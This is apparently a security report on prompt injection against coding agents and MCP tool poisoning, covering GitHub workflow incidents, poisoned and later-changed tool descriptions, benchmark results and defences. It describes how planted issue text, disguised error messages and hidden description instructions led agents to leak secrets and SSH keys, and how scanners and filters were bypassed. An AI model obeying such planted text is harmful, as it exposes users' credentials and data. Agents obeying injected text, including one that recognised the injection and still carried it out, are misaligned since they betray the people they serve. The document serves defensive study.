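Attackers still try command injection too. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) relays a report that someone posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments with hidden shell commands to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. Researchers found evidence that the commands ran in two cases. The posts targeted workflows that insert text directly into shell code, so they aren't evidence of attacks on agents, but they show how quickly one person can try the same text on many projects.

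### Who may start Anthropic's agent

Anthropic's workflow component for Claude Code has a stronger default, running only when the person who triggered it has write access to the repository. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, found that this check accepted every GitHub App, a type of automated account, on the assumption that the repository's administrators had installed it. But anyone can create such an app and use it to open issues in public repositories where it isn't installed.

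RyotaK then wrote an issue that looked like an error message from a tool. Claude tried to recover from the supposed error by following the instructions in it, and wrote the workflow's secrets into the issue. An attacker could exchange those secrets for a token with write access to the repository. The component's own repository was among those at risk, so an attacker could have passed malicious code to every project that used the component. RyotaK reported the problem on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed the check four days later.

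A second problem came from a setting that lets anyone start the agent. Anthropic called it risky in its documentation, but it was used in an official example workflow for sorting issues, which many projects copied. The setting was unsafe even if the agent only had permission to edit issues. An attacker who obtained that permission could wait for a trusted person to mention Claude in an issue, then change the text before the agent fetched it. The permission check would pass because the trusted person had triggered the workflow.

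Anthropic now makes the component ignore issues and comments that someone edits after the workflow starts. It also stopped publishing summaries of the agent's work by default and removed secrets from the programs that Claude Code launches. RyotaK still advises against letting strangers start the agent, and says he has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system.

### One pattern across three companies

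In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings. In each case, text planted on GitHub made the agent reveal credentials, which the attacker could then collect on GitHub.

| Agent | Where the instructions were | What started the agent | Company's response |
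|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Someone opened the pull request | Blocked one command and updated the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | Someone opened the issue or commented on it | Added warnings to the system prompt |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue | A developer assigned the issue to the agent | Called it a known limitation of the design |

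GitHub's agent had the most protection. GitHub filtered secrets out of the agent's shell, scanned changes for keys before publishing them, and blocked most network addresses. Guan got past all three because the secrets were still available in other programs on the same machine, the scanner didn't recognise them once they were encoded, and the firewall had to allow connections to GitHub itself.

In his own account, reposted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), Guan quotes Anthropic as saying that its review tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". He considers blocking a single command inadequate, because other commands can read the same secrets, and instead recommends listing the few tools an agent may use. He also notes that the pull-request route is limited because GitHub, by default, withholds secrets from workflows that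 run on changes proposed from an outsider's copy of the project. Some projects use a type of trigger that removes this protection.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that Anthropic paid Guan $100 but issued no public advisory or CVE number. Automated security checks rely heavily on such records, so they may not have warned projects still using an old version.

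In July of the same year, Noma Security published GitLost, an attack on Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents in pipelines. Levi explains in *GitLost* that an issue in an organisation's public repository could make the agent reveal data from its private repositories. The result is much like that of the Invariant Labs demonstration, but no user had to ask about the issue. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, reports that the agent needed read access across the whole organisation. Cross found no confirmed case of real attackers using the attack.

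At the Black Hat conference in August, Novee presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single untrusted issue could compromise a development workflow. In November, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described how an injection in the workflow that labels Codex issues could be the first step towards tampering with the published Codex package. An agent that only chooses labels can therefore still be dangerous if the machine it runs on has access to other resources.

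A malicious file can also take over a pipeline without misleading the model. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* explains that when Gemini CLI ran without a user, it automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) says that a crafted settings file could run code before the program's sandbox (a restricted environment) started. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, and Google fixed it in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of the workflow component.

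### The Cline release

In February 2026 a weakness of this kind contributed to an unauthorised release of Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers had added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands.

The issue-sorting workflow had no permission to change Cline's code or publish releases. But Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* showed how an attacker could use it to compromise the workflow that published a new test version every night. The two workflows shared a cache, a store of files kept to save time. An attacker who ran code in the issue-sorting workflow could replace files in the cache, and the nightly workflow would later load them while it had access to the keys for publishing Cline. In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, Claude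 Opus 4.5 ran the planted command in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many attempts he made.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January and received no substantive reply to several messages. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company then deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to release a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the agent that Zhao and colleagues later tested. The release stayed available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads.

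Cline says that the release contained no malicious code and that nobody accessed users' data. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before he published. He considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious first step in the attack but couldn't confirm that the attacker used it.

Cline has since stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing keys, and replaced its long-lived publishing token with proof of identity that GitHub issues for each run. It also removed the agents that sorted issues, and says any future ones will be read-only and have no shell. A project that still wants automatic labels could adapt the design tptacek proposed for support tickets by running the model on a machine without publishing keys and having ordinary code apply the label the model chooses.

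## Tool descriptions and updates written by the supplier

Whoever released the unauthorised version of Cline had a token for publishing under its name. An attacker with such a token for an MCP server can replace the server's code and rewrite the tool descriptions sent to every connected agent. A dishonest supplier can make the same changes without stealing a token.

Suppose the bicycle shop's developer adds a free MCP server that looks up shipping rates. The model needs the tool's description to decide whether to call the tool, so the model usually receives the supplier's text with every request, including requests about crashes or support tickets. The supplier can therefore influence the agent even if nobody looks up a shipping rate.

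### Instructions in descriptions and parameters

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, which Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer published on 1 April 2025, calls this attack tool poisoning. The notification covers instructions hidden in a description, descriptions that change after the user has approved them, and descriptions that alter how an agent uses another server's tools. It appears to be the first public account of all three, and *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), a paper on defences for agents, credits Invariant Labs with naming them.

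In one test, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description included instructions to read certain files first and copy them into an extra text parameter. The files held an SSH key, which gives access to remote computers, and credentials for the user's other MCP servers. Cursor followed the instructions, and the call sent the files to the attacker's server. Cursor showed the user a dialog to confirm the call, but it left out most of the input, including the key.

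A supplier can also use a tool's parameters to extract data. *MCP Tools*, written by Beretta, Carlock and Pease for the software company Elastic, describes a code-formatting tool with a "context" parameter and instructions in its description to provide the whole conversation. GitHub Copilot filled the parameter with part of its system prompt, a list of its tools and details of the user's project. The paper adds that a suggestive parameter name, such as `summary_of_environment_details`, may be enough without any description.

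### Changes after approval

Some clients ask the user to approve a server's tools at installation. The server can later return a different description under the same tool name, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. A supplier that runs the server on its own computers can make this change without the user installing anything.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server were connected to the same client. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use. The new text made the agent fetch the user's messages through the WhatsApp server and expose them. The NSA warns that an approved server can often change what it does or which data it uses without new approval. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats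 to the protocol, says current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

Researchers have tested changes made after approval less than the other variants. According to *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), the benchmark MCPTox covers poisoned descriptions but not these later changes. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) partly fills this gap by testing agents on servers that behave honestly at first and then turn hostile. It found substantial susceptibility among the six agents tested, all of which were frontier agents at the time.

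### One server's text and another server's tools

The WhatsApp attack also relied on interference between servers, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing. The company had shown a simpler case with Cursor, a trusted email server and a malicious server that again offered a tool for adding numbers. In the tool's description, the attacker wrote that, for technical reasons, all emails had to go to a different address. When the user asked Cursor to email a particular person, it sent the message to the attacker without mentioning the change.

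The attack worked because the model had text from both suppliers in one context. The malicious tool was never called, so the user's log showed only a call to the trusted email tool. The email server's operator couldn't have prevented the attack, because the server's code and description worked as intended.

A malicious server can also copy the name of another server's tool. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends that clients tell such tools apart, for example by adding a server identifier to each name. It warns against using the name a server gives itself as that identifier, since another server may use the same one. In an example from Beretta and colleagues, an attacker copies the name of a file-reading tool and describes the copy as a more secure replacement.

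### MCPTox

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built 1,348 test cases from 353 tools on 45 real MCP servers. In each case, they placed a poisoned tool's description in the system prompt alongside those of a server's genuine tools, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which tool it tried to call. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool for the harmful action, so the poisoned tool never had to run.

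Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid runs on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. The most effective attacks changed one detail of an action the user had requested, such as an email's recipient, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks meant to make the model perform an unrelated action succeeded 26.7% or 36.7% of the time, depending on what triggered them.

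More capable models were often easier to attack. Qwen3-8B followed the poisoned descriptions in 14.0% of runs with its reasoning mode off and 41.8% with it on. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following.

The researchers also moved instructions that an older benchmark had planted in tool results into tool descriptions. The success rate on Qwen3-8B with reasoning fell to 0.1%. A tool result arrives in the middle of a task, but a description is in the context from the start, so they think an instruction placed there has to state when the agent should act. A model's resistance to injections in tool results is therefore poor evidence of how it will handle a well-written injection in a description, and the reverse is probably also true.

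### Newer models and real tool calls

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested mostly newer models in July 2026. They combined 18 models with 45 attack scenarios and 12 setups, of which 11 used a framework (a software library that connects a model to its tools) and one used OpenAI's interface without a framework. Most scenarios used poisoned descriptions, but some placed the attack elsewhere, such as in tool results. The agents' tool calls were actually executed, and a server standing in for the attacker logged whatever reached it.

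Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid runs, or 22.9%. The rate depended mostly on the model:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Refusals had become common in at least one model, Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused and cited the poisoned description in 223 of 530 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of those it identified the attack as a prompt injection and then carried it out. Newer models weren't always safer, since Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as Mistral Large 2.

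GPT-5.5 never followed an injection in an ordinary tool result in the tests by Sehwag and colleagues, but it failed in about one run in eight here. The tasks and wordings differ, so the comparison is loose. But OpenAI's format ranks tool documentation far above tool results, so a model trained to respect that ranking might well follow instructions in a description more readily than those in a result.

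The 22.9% covers outcomes of varying severity. The attacker's server received the planted secret in 255 runs. In another 487, it was contacted but did not receive the secret. In the other 1,371, the agent made a harmful call, but nothing reached the attacker's server. Most of those calls went to tools on the malicious MCP server, which in the experiment only recorded them. A real attacker would have received whatever data the calls contained.

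The wording also affected the success rate. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded 66.0% of the time, while text hidden in special Unicode characters failed in all 209 runs. All the scenarios built on published techniques, so some models may have done well partly because their training data included similar attacks.

### Malicious code needs no injection

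An MCP server is also a program, so a malicious one may not need to influence the model. If the developer installs the shipping-rate server as an ordinary package, its code runs with the developer's permissions and can itself read the SSH key and send it out. This is a conventional supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker reaches victims through software they install, and even a model that ignored every injection couldn't prevent it.

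A poisoned description is more useful to the attacker when the server's code can't reach the data directly:

| Where the server runs | What its own code can reach | What a poisoned description adds |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's computer, without restrictions | The developer's files, stored keys and network | Mainly concealment, because the code can look harmless in a review |
| On the developer's computer, in a sandbox | Only what the sandbox allows | Access to whatever the agent's other tools can reach |
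| On the supplier's computers | Only what the agent sends | Access to whatever the agent's other tools can reach |

Both arrangements are common. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) found that 73.1% of version records in the official MCP registry list a package to install and 35.9% list a remote address. A remote server can also exploit ordinary flaws in the client. Beretta and colleagues cite a flaw in the program mcp-remote that let a malicious server run code on the connected computer.

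### How common poisoned descriptions are

The registry held 21,643 servers in August 2026. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them and searched it for typical signs of tool poisoning, such as instructions to hide an action from the user. He found no cases. When a search of *n* servers finds nothing, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval he used is

p = z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

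For 14,353 servers, the limit is 0.027%, or about four servers. It is probably too low, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it examined. Based on those 4,238 repositories alone, the limit would be about 0.09%.

Kraishan acknowledges that the scanner could also have missed disguised instructions. The code in a public repository may differ from what a remote server runs, and a single snapshot can't show whether a supplier plans to change a description later. The count still suggests that crude poisoning was rare in the official registry.

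Li and Gao's *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found suspicious tool metadata in 6, 2, 9 and 1 servers from four other registries, all third-party. These servers included a deliberately vulnerable teaching example and five whose developers had referred to other tools, apparently without realising that this could mislead an agent.

Changes to servers, by contrast, are common. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their registry description or another detail without changing any identifier. In a change closer to a rug pull, 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so nobody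 can use it to check whether a tool's description has changed.

### What the specification asks for

The current Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit how often clients can call tools. It advises clients to show users which tools the model has and the input to each call. In the Cursor test, showing the full input could have let the user see the stolen key.

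The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification says that clients should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also says that hosts must obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool, but the specification's page on tools only recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call. The overview acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce these principles itself.

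Servers that support change notices should send them when their tool list changes, but only to clients that have asked for them. The protocol's page on tools doesn't require renewed approval after a change. It forbids servers to change their lists as a side effect of other requests, which would rule out the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration, but a malicious server can ignore that rule. The list of changes for the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes nothing on signing or pinning tool definitions.

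### Who should check the text

Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate check of tool descriptions in any of the 11 frameworks. Two happened to block some attacks, Pydantic AI because it rejects duplicate tool names and AG2 because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed.

They sent five reports about such weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The makers of the official MCP development kit said that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain said its library was meant to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes Haystack, expects users to vet servers as they would any outside service, but it agreed to clarify its documentation.

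Microsoft's position is reasonable for a server that runs unrestricted on the user's computer, because the server's supplier can already do anything the user can. The position is weaker for a remote server that a user trusts with a shipping address but not with a customer database.

### Pinned versions and renewed approval

Invariant Labs recommends that clients pin each server and its tools. With pinning, a client computes a hash of the tool's definition when the user approves it:

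h₀ = H(name, description, parameters)

A hash is a short value that, in practice, changes whenever the input does. The client recalculates the hash each time it fetches the tool list and blocks the tool if the new hash *h₁* differs from the earlier hash *h₀*. This would have caught the changed description in the WhatsApp attack. The hash has to include the parameters, since an attacker can use their names and descriptions too.

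Pinning a tool's description doesn't help if the original description was malicious. The supplier of a remote server can also change what its code does without changing the description. A developer can pin the package of a local server, but then has to update the pin to get security fixes. Someone who had pinned an old version of Anthropic's Git server, for example, would still have its flaws.

After a change, the client can ask the user to approve the tool again. This works only if the client shows the whole text and highlights the changes, and if requests are rare enough for users to read them. Frequent updates make that difficult. Among the servers that changed their registry entries, the median gap between changed versions was one day. Kraishan recommends requiring new consent when a remote address moves to another host, which happens much less often than a rewrite of the description.

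### Signed registries and scanning

A signature lets a client verify who published a package and that nobody altered it afterwards. It doesn't show that the publisher is honest, and an attacker who steals the signing key can sign a malicious release. A remote server can also return any tool description even if the package is signed, so the signature would have to cover the tool definitions. Kraishan wants the registry to store a version of those definitions and let clients compare it with the previous one. The NSA suggests that organisations review servers and list the ones they accept in an internal registry. This limits the choice of suppliers, but organisations still need to check for later changes.

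Scanners check a description for suspicious text when a client first receives it. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, 6 of them because they mentioned another tool on the same server. It missed attacks phrased as company policy, written in another language or delivered in tool results.

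Because poisoned descriptions are rare, most alarms would be false. If 10 of 10,000 descriptions were poisoned, a scanner with these rates would catch about four and wrongly flag about 720 others. That may be acceptable for a registry with staff to review the alarms, but a user who sees mostly false alarms will learn to dismiss them.

*Weighing the Envelope* mentions a proposal called TRUSTDESC that avoids the supplier's wording by generating a description from the tool's code. This requires access to the code, which a client generally lacks for a remote server. *TrustShiftProbe* tested a defence that monitors a server's behaviour over time. The monitor reduced deception by servers that had turned hostile, but when a server stopped performing its function, the monitor could only detect the failure.

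## What limits the harm across all sources

The bicycle shop's developer has an agent that reads support tickets, crash reports, public issues and tool descriptions, sometimes in a single session. Securing one of these sources doesn't secure the others, so the developer also needs measures that work wherever the text came from. Some make the model less likely to follow planted text, and others limit the damage when it does.

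### How well current models resist

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, holds public competitions in which people try to make leading models follow planted instructions. With the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers, it built a benchmark from the attacks that tended to work on more than one model. The attacks are designed to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making payments, while an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen.

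The benchmark is now commonly used. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists it among the outside tests of a new model. The figures below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, both published in September 2026. A system card is a report on a new model's abilities and risks.

| Model | Chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts | Reported by |
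|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with a single attempt. Its failures were mostly in screen-based work, where the 15-attempt rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use. The tool-use result is encouraging for tickets, crash reports and issues, which usually reach an agent through tools.

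The two companies' figures aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI's are for a version of Astra with safeguards on, whereas Gray Swan tested the Claude models without any protection specific to prompt injection. Anthropic also reports only on models that the competitors hadn't targeted, because people tailor their attacks to the models they're attacking. The attack texts are also fixed, while a real attacker can rewrite one that fails.

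In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, Astra resisted indirect injections in 99.79% of cases, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so the score mainly measures how well the model resists the kind of attack it was trained against.

Anthropic's card includes harder tests, with these results for Fable 5.1:

| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with added safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with added safeguards |
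|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

In the first three tests, Gray Swan's Shade, an attacker that improves with practice, had 200 attempts at each scenario. The safeguards were probes that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The browsing test allowed ten attempts per scenario, using attacks first developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Its safeguards also included a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

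The coding figures are pessimistic in one respect, because Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios that Gray Swan used for the test. Anthropic points out that a real attacker usually can't study the target and risks discovery with every attempt. The browsing test recorded zero successes in 110 scenarios, but by the formula Kraishan used for poisoned tool descriptions, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3.4% of such scenarios.

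The coding tests also showed one safeguard interfering with another. When a separate classifier flags a request as possible hacking, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among them. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, which may have included the best attacks, so this result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is immune. A developer who chooses a model for its resistance to prompt injection should still check which model will answer.

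Independent results are less reassuring. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks combined with 56 attack scenarios, for 41,824 attack runs. A substantial share of the attacks changed what the agents did, and agents rarely refused explicitly. More capable models were not necessarily more resistant, which agrees with the MCPTox results for tool descriptions.

### Why low rates still matter

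The calculation for contact forms applies to every source. If an attacker plants 100 independent items that each succeed 1% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a better model reduces the rate to 0.1%, the chance with 100 items falls to about 10%. The attacker can restore the 63% chance by planting 1,000 items, which is easy where a script can post them.

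The formula usually overstates the risk to a single target. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older model at three numbers of attempts. Applying the formula to the single-attempt rate gives much higher figures for long series:

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
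| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If 90 of 100 agents never follow a certain kind of planted text and the other ten follow it one time in ten, the average rate is 1%. Sending 100 items to each agent would then compromise about ten agents, rather than the 63 expected if every agent had a 1% rate. Anthropic's browsing test shows the same clustering. Its 29 successes came from 10 scenarios, but independent attempts with the same average success rate would have spread them across about 26.

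The harm can also be greater when attacks don't succeed or fail independently. Many companies use the same few models, so a text that works on one company's agent will probably work on others. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it. An attacker who learns from failures also has a higher chance of success with each new attempt. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how bad a company's worst week might be.

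### Marking untrusted text

The easiest measures help the model recognise outsiders' text. One is to give the text its proper message role, as described for site chatbots. Another is spotlighting, in which the agent's software marks the text and the system prompt tells the model to treat marked text as data. Chrome for Developers (2026) compares two spotlighting methods in its June guidance for agent builders.

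Delimiting puts the text between tags or unusual characters. It adds few tokens, and developers can still read the result when debugging. But an attacker who guesses the closing tag can include it in a review, so that whatever follows appears to be outside the marked area. The model may also mistake some other part of the text for the end. Chrome for Developers considers delimiting suitable only where the risk is low. A new random tag for each request would prevent guessing but not the model's mistakes.

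Base64 encoding rewrites the text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, so an attacker can't imitate a tag or a heading in it. The encoding turns every three bytes into four characters, and Chrome for Developers puts the increase in text and tokens at about 33%. The increase in tokens may be larger, because a common English word often takes a single token and its encoded form usually doesn't.

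The model still has to decode the text to use it, so the planted instruction still reaches the model. Chrome's sample system prompt instructs the model to decode the text only to evaluate it and never to follow commands inside. A weaker model may also decode the text incorrectly, which would give a shopper worse answers about honest reviews.

An agent can use WebMCP's label for untrusted output to decide which results to mark, but a malicious page will leave the label off. Chrome's sample prompt avoids this problem by classifying everything that arrives through WebMCP as untrusted.

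Of the defences that INFUSE compared, stricter instructions to the model were the most effective single measure, though their effect on ordinary work varied between models. Other results are mixed. Wrapping retrieved text in tags helped OpenAI's models in tests by Kaya and colleagues but made Gemini 2.5 Pro easier to attack, and Tenet's fake repair instructions worked despite its warning about tool output. Developers therefore have to test such marking on the model they use, and again when the model changes.

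### Classifiers and checking models

A classifier inspects text before the agent's model receives it. Chrome for Developers recommends scanning the page and the tool descriptions before any tool runs, then scanning each result. If the classifier finds an injection, the software returns an error instead of the text. Every scan takes time and computing power, and a false alarm can hide a crash report or customer complaint.

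Classifiers work best on attacks that resemble their training examples. INFUSE found that classifiers built to detect harmful chat messages did poorly on instructions embedded in an agent's surroundings. Detectors similarly missed nearly all of Shah's planted log entries. Attackers who adapt their wording have beaten many published detectors, and *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found leading models and state-of-the-art defences still vulnerable to these adaptive attacks.

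How much a classifier helps also depends on the model it protects. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, Anthropic's probes reduced the attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. For Sonnet 5 with its reasoning switched off, they reduced it only from 40.30% to 37.51%.

A second model, which Chrome for Developers calls a critic, can compare each planned tool call with the user's request, typically without seeing the untrusted text. If the shop's developer asks for a summary of new tickets and the agent plans to read the table of access tokens, the critic can reject the call. It can also check whether a call includes personal information that the tool doesn't need.

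A critic needs an extra model call for each action it checks, and it lacks some of the information required for a good decision. If the developer asks the agent to email a supplier, the critic may not have the supplier's address, so it can't distinguish a genuine one from an attacker's. The most successful attacks in MCPTox changed this sort of detail. A vague request such as "sort out the crash" gives the critic little to compare the action with, because installing a package could be part of the repair. The planned call may also contain words copied from the attacker's text, so the critic isn't completely isolated from it.

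Anthropic combines both measures in auto mode, which is now the default in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's system card, an attack would have to defeat the two layers independently. But the combined protection depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks. If one layer misses 20% of attacks and the other misses 10%, then 2% get through both if their errors are unrelated, but 10% get through if the first layer also misses everything the second does. A planted instruction that looks like a normal part of the job could get past both.

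### Limits outside the model

Other measures limit the harm even when the model follows planted instructions, because ordinary software enforces them. They must be in place before the agent reads any untrusted content.

- **Read-only access** prevents an agent from changing or deleting records through that connection, but not from leaking them through another tool.
- **Narrow credentials** restrict what the agent can reach. For example, a database account for one customer's ticket can't read another's. Somebody has to create and maintain these accounts, and an agent with too few rights fails at legitimate work.
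- **Limits on destinations** prevent the agent from contacting addresses that the task doesn't require. They help little when the attacker can collect the data from an approved site, as in the attack on Comet.
- **Size limits** make the software reject a tool result above a certain length. Chrome for Developers recommends them because more untrusted text gives an attacker more room for an elaborate attack, and because an overfull context can push out information the model needs. They would have suited the Salesforce contact form with its 42,000-character field, but a short instruction still gets through.

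The advice from Supabase to keep agents away from production data also works for every source.

### The rule of two

A developer with several tools needs a way to decide which combinations are acceptable. Meta proposed one in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrusted input;
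- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or the developer should have another reliable way to check what it does. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more cases, because C includes changing things as well as sending data out.

The shop's developer could divide the agent's work into separate sessions:

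| Session | Properties | What the agent does | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting public issues | A and C | Labels issues, with no access to customers' data or private code | Get issues labelled wrongly |
| Answering questions about tickets | A and B | Reads tickets and orders and reports to the developer, with no way to write or send anything | Make the report false |
| Changing the payment code | B and C | Edits private code, with no text from outsiders | Nothing through planted text |

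As the last column shows, an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. With A and C, the damage depends on what the agent can change, and an agent that controlled the shop's prices could do a lot of damage without any private data.

The sessions also have to stay separate. If the agent saves a summary of the tickets and loads it in the session where it changes the payment code, that session contains untrusted input. A code library also brings in untrusted input if the developer has no particular reason to trust its author. Deciding whether to trust text requires finding out who could have written it, which can be hard once software has copied it a few times.

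### Asking the user

Supervision usually means asking the user to approve an action in a dialog box. This is a strong safeguard if the user reads the dialog and understands what will happen. Chrome for Developers recommends that agents assume a page's tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly indicate otherwise. This caution leads to many approval requests, most of them for harmless actions.

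If an agent asks for approval 50 times each working day and one request in 10,000 results from an attack, its user will see a malicious request about once every 200 working days. On all the other days, clicking "approve" without reading saves time and causes no harm, so the user learns to do it. Buttons that approve every future call make approval without reading automatic.

An agent should therefore ask for approval rarely, and when the user can judge the request. A user can judge a request to send €300 to a named recipient, or to publish a file whose full contents are shown, but not a request to run a long command that extends past the edge of the window. Actions may need no approval if the software records them and lets the user easily undo them.

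OpenAI measured the effect of a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask. It placed agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, and counted unintended outcomes.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
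| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy greatly reduced unauthorised transactions by the older model but had no clear effect on data leaks by the newer one. A payment is easy to recognise as something to ask about, but sharing a document is routine office work, and the mistake may be giving the wrong people access.

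These tests covered agents' mistakes, not planted text. OpenAI's policy also consists of instructions to the model, so a model misled by an attacker may not stop to ask. Software that intercepts every payment would show the dialog regardless of what the model generated. That software should also write the dialog's text, because an agent's summary of the action could repeat the attacker's account of it.

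### Tracking where data came from

Labeling data can let the software ask fewer questions, because it then needs to ask only when data is about to go somewhere it shouldn't. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines such labels with the separation of models discussed for support tickets. A privileged model plans the work without seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

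Suppose the shop used CaMeL and the developer asked it to email the invoice requested in the latest ticket to the customer who wrote it.

1. The privileged model receives only the developer's request. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, finds the order number, fetches that order's invoice and emails it to the ticket's sender.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the ticket and labels the text as coming from a stranger.
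3. The quarantined model reads the ticket and extracts the order number. The interpreter accepts only a number.
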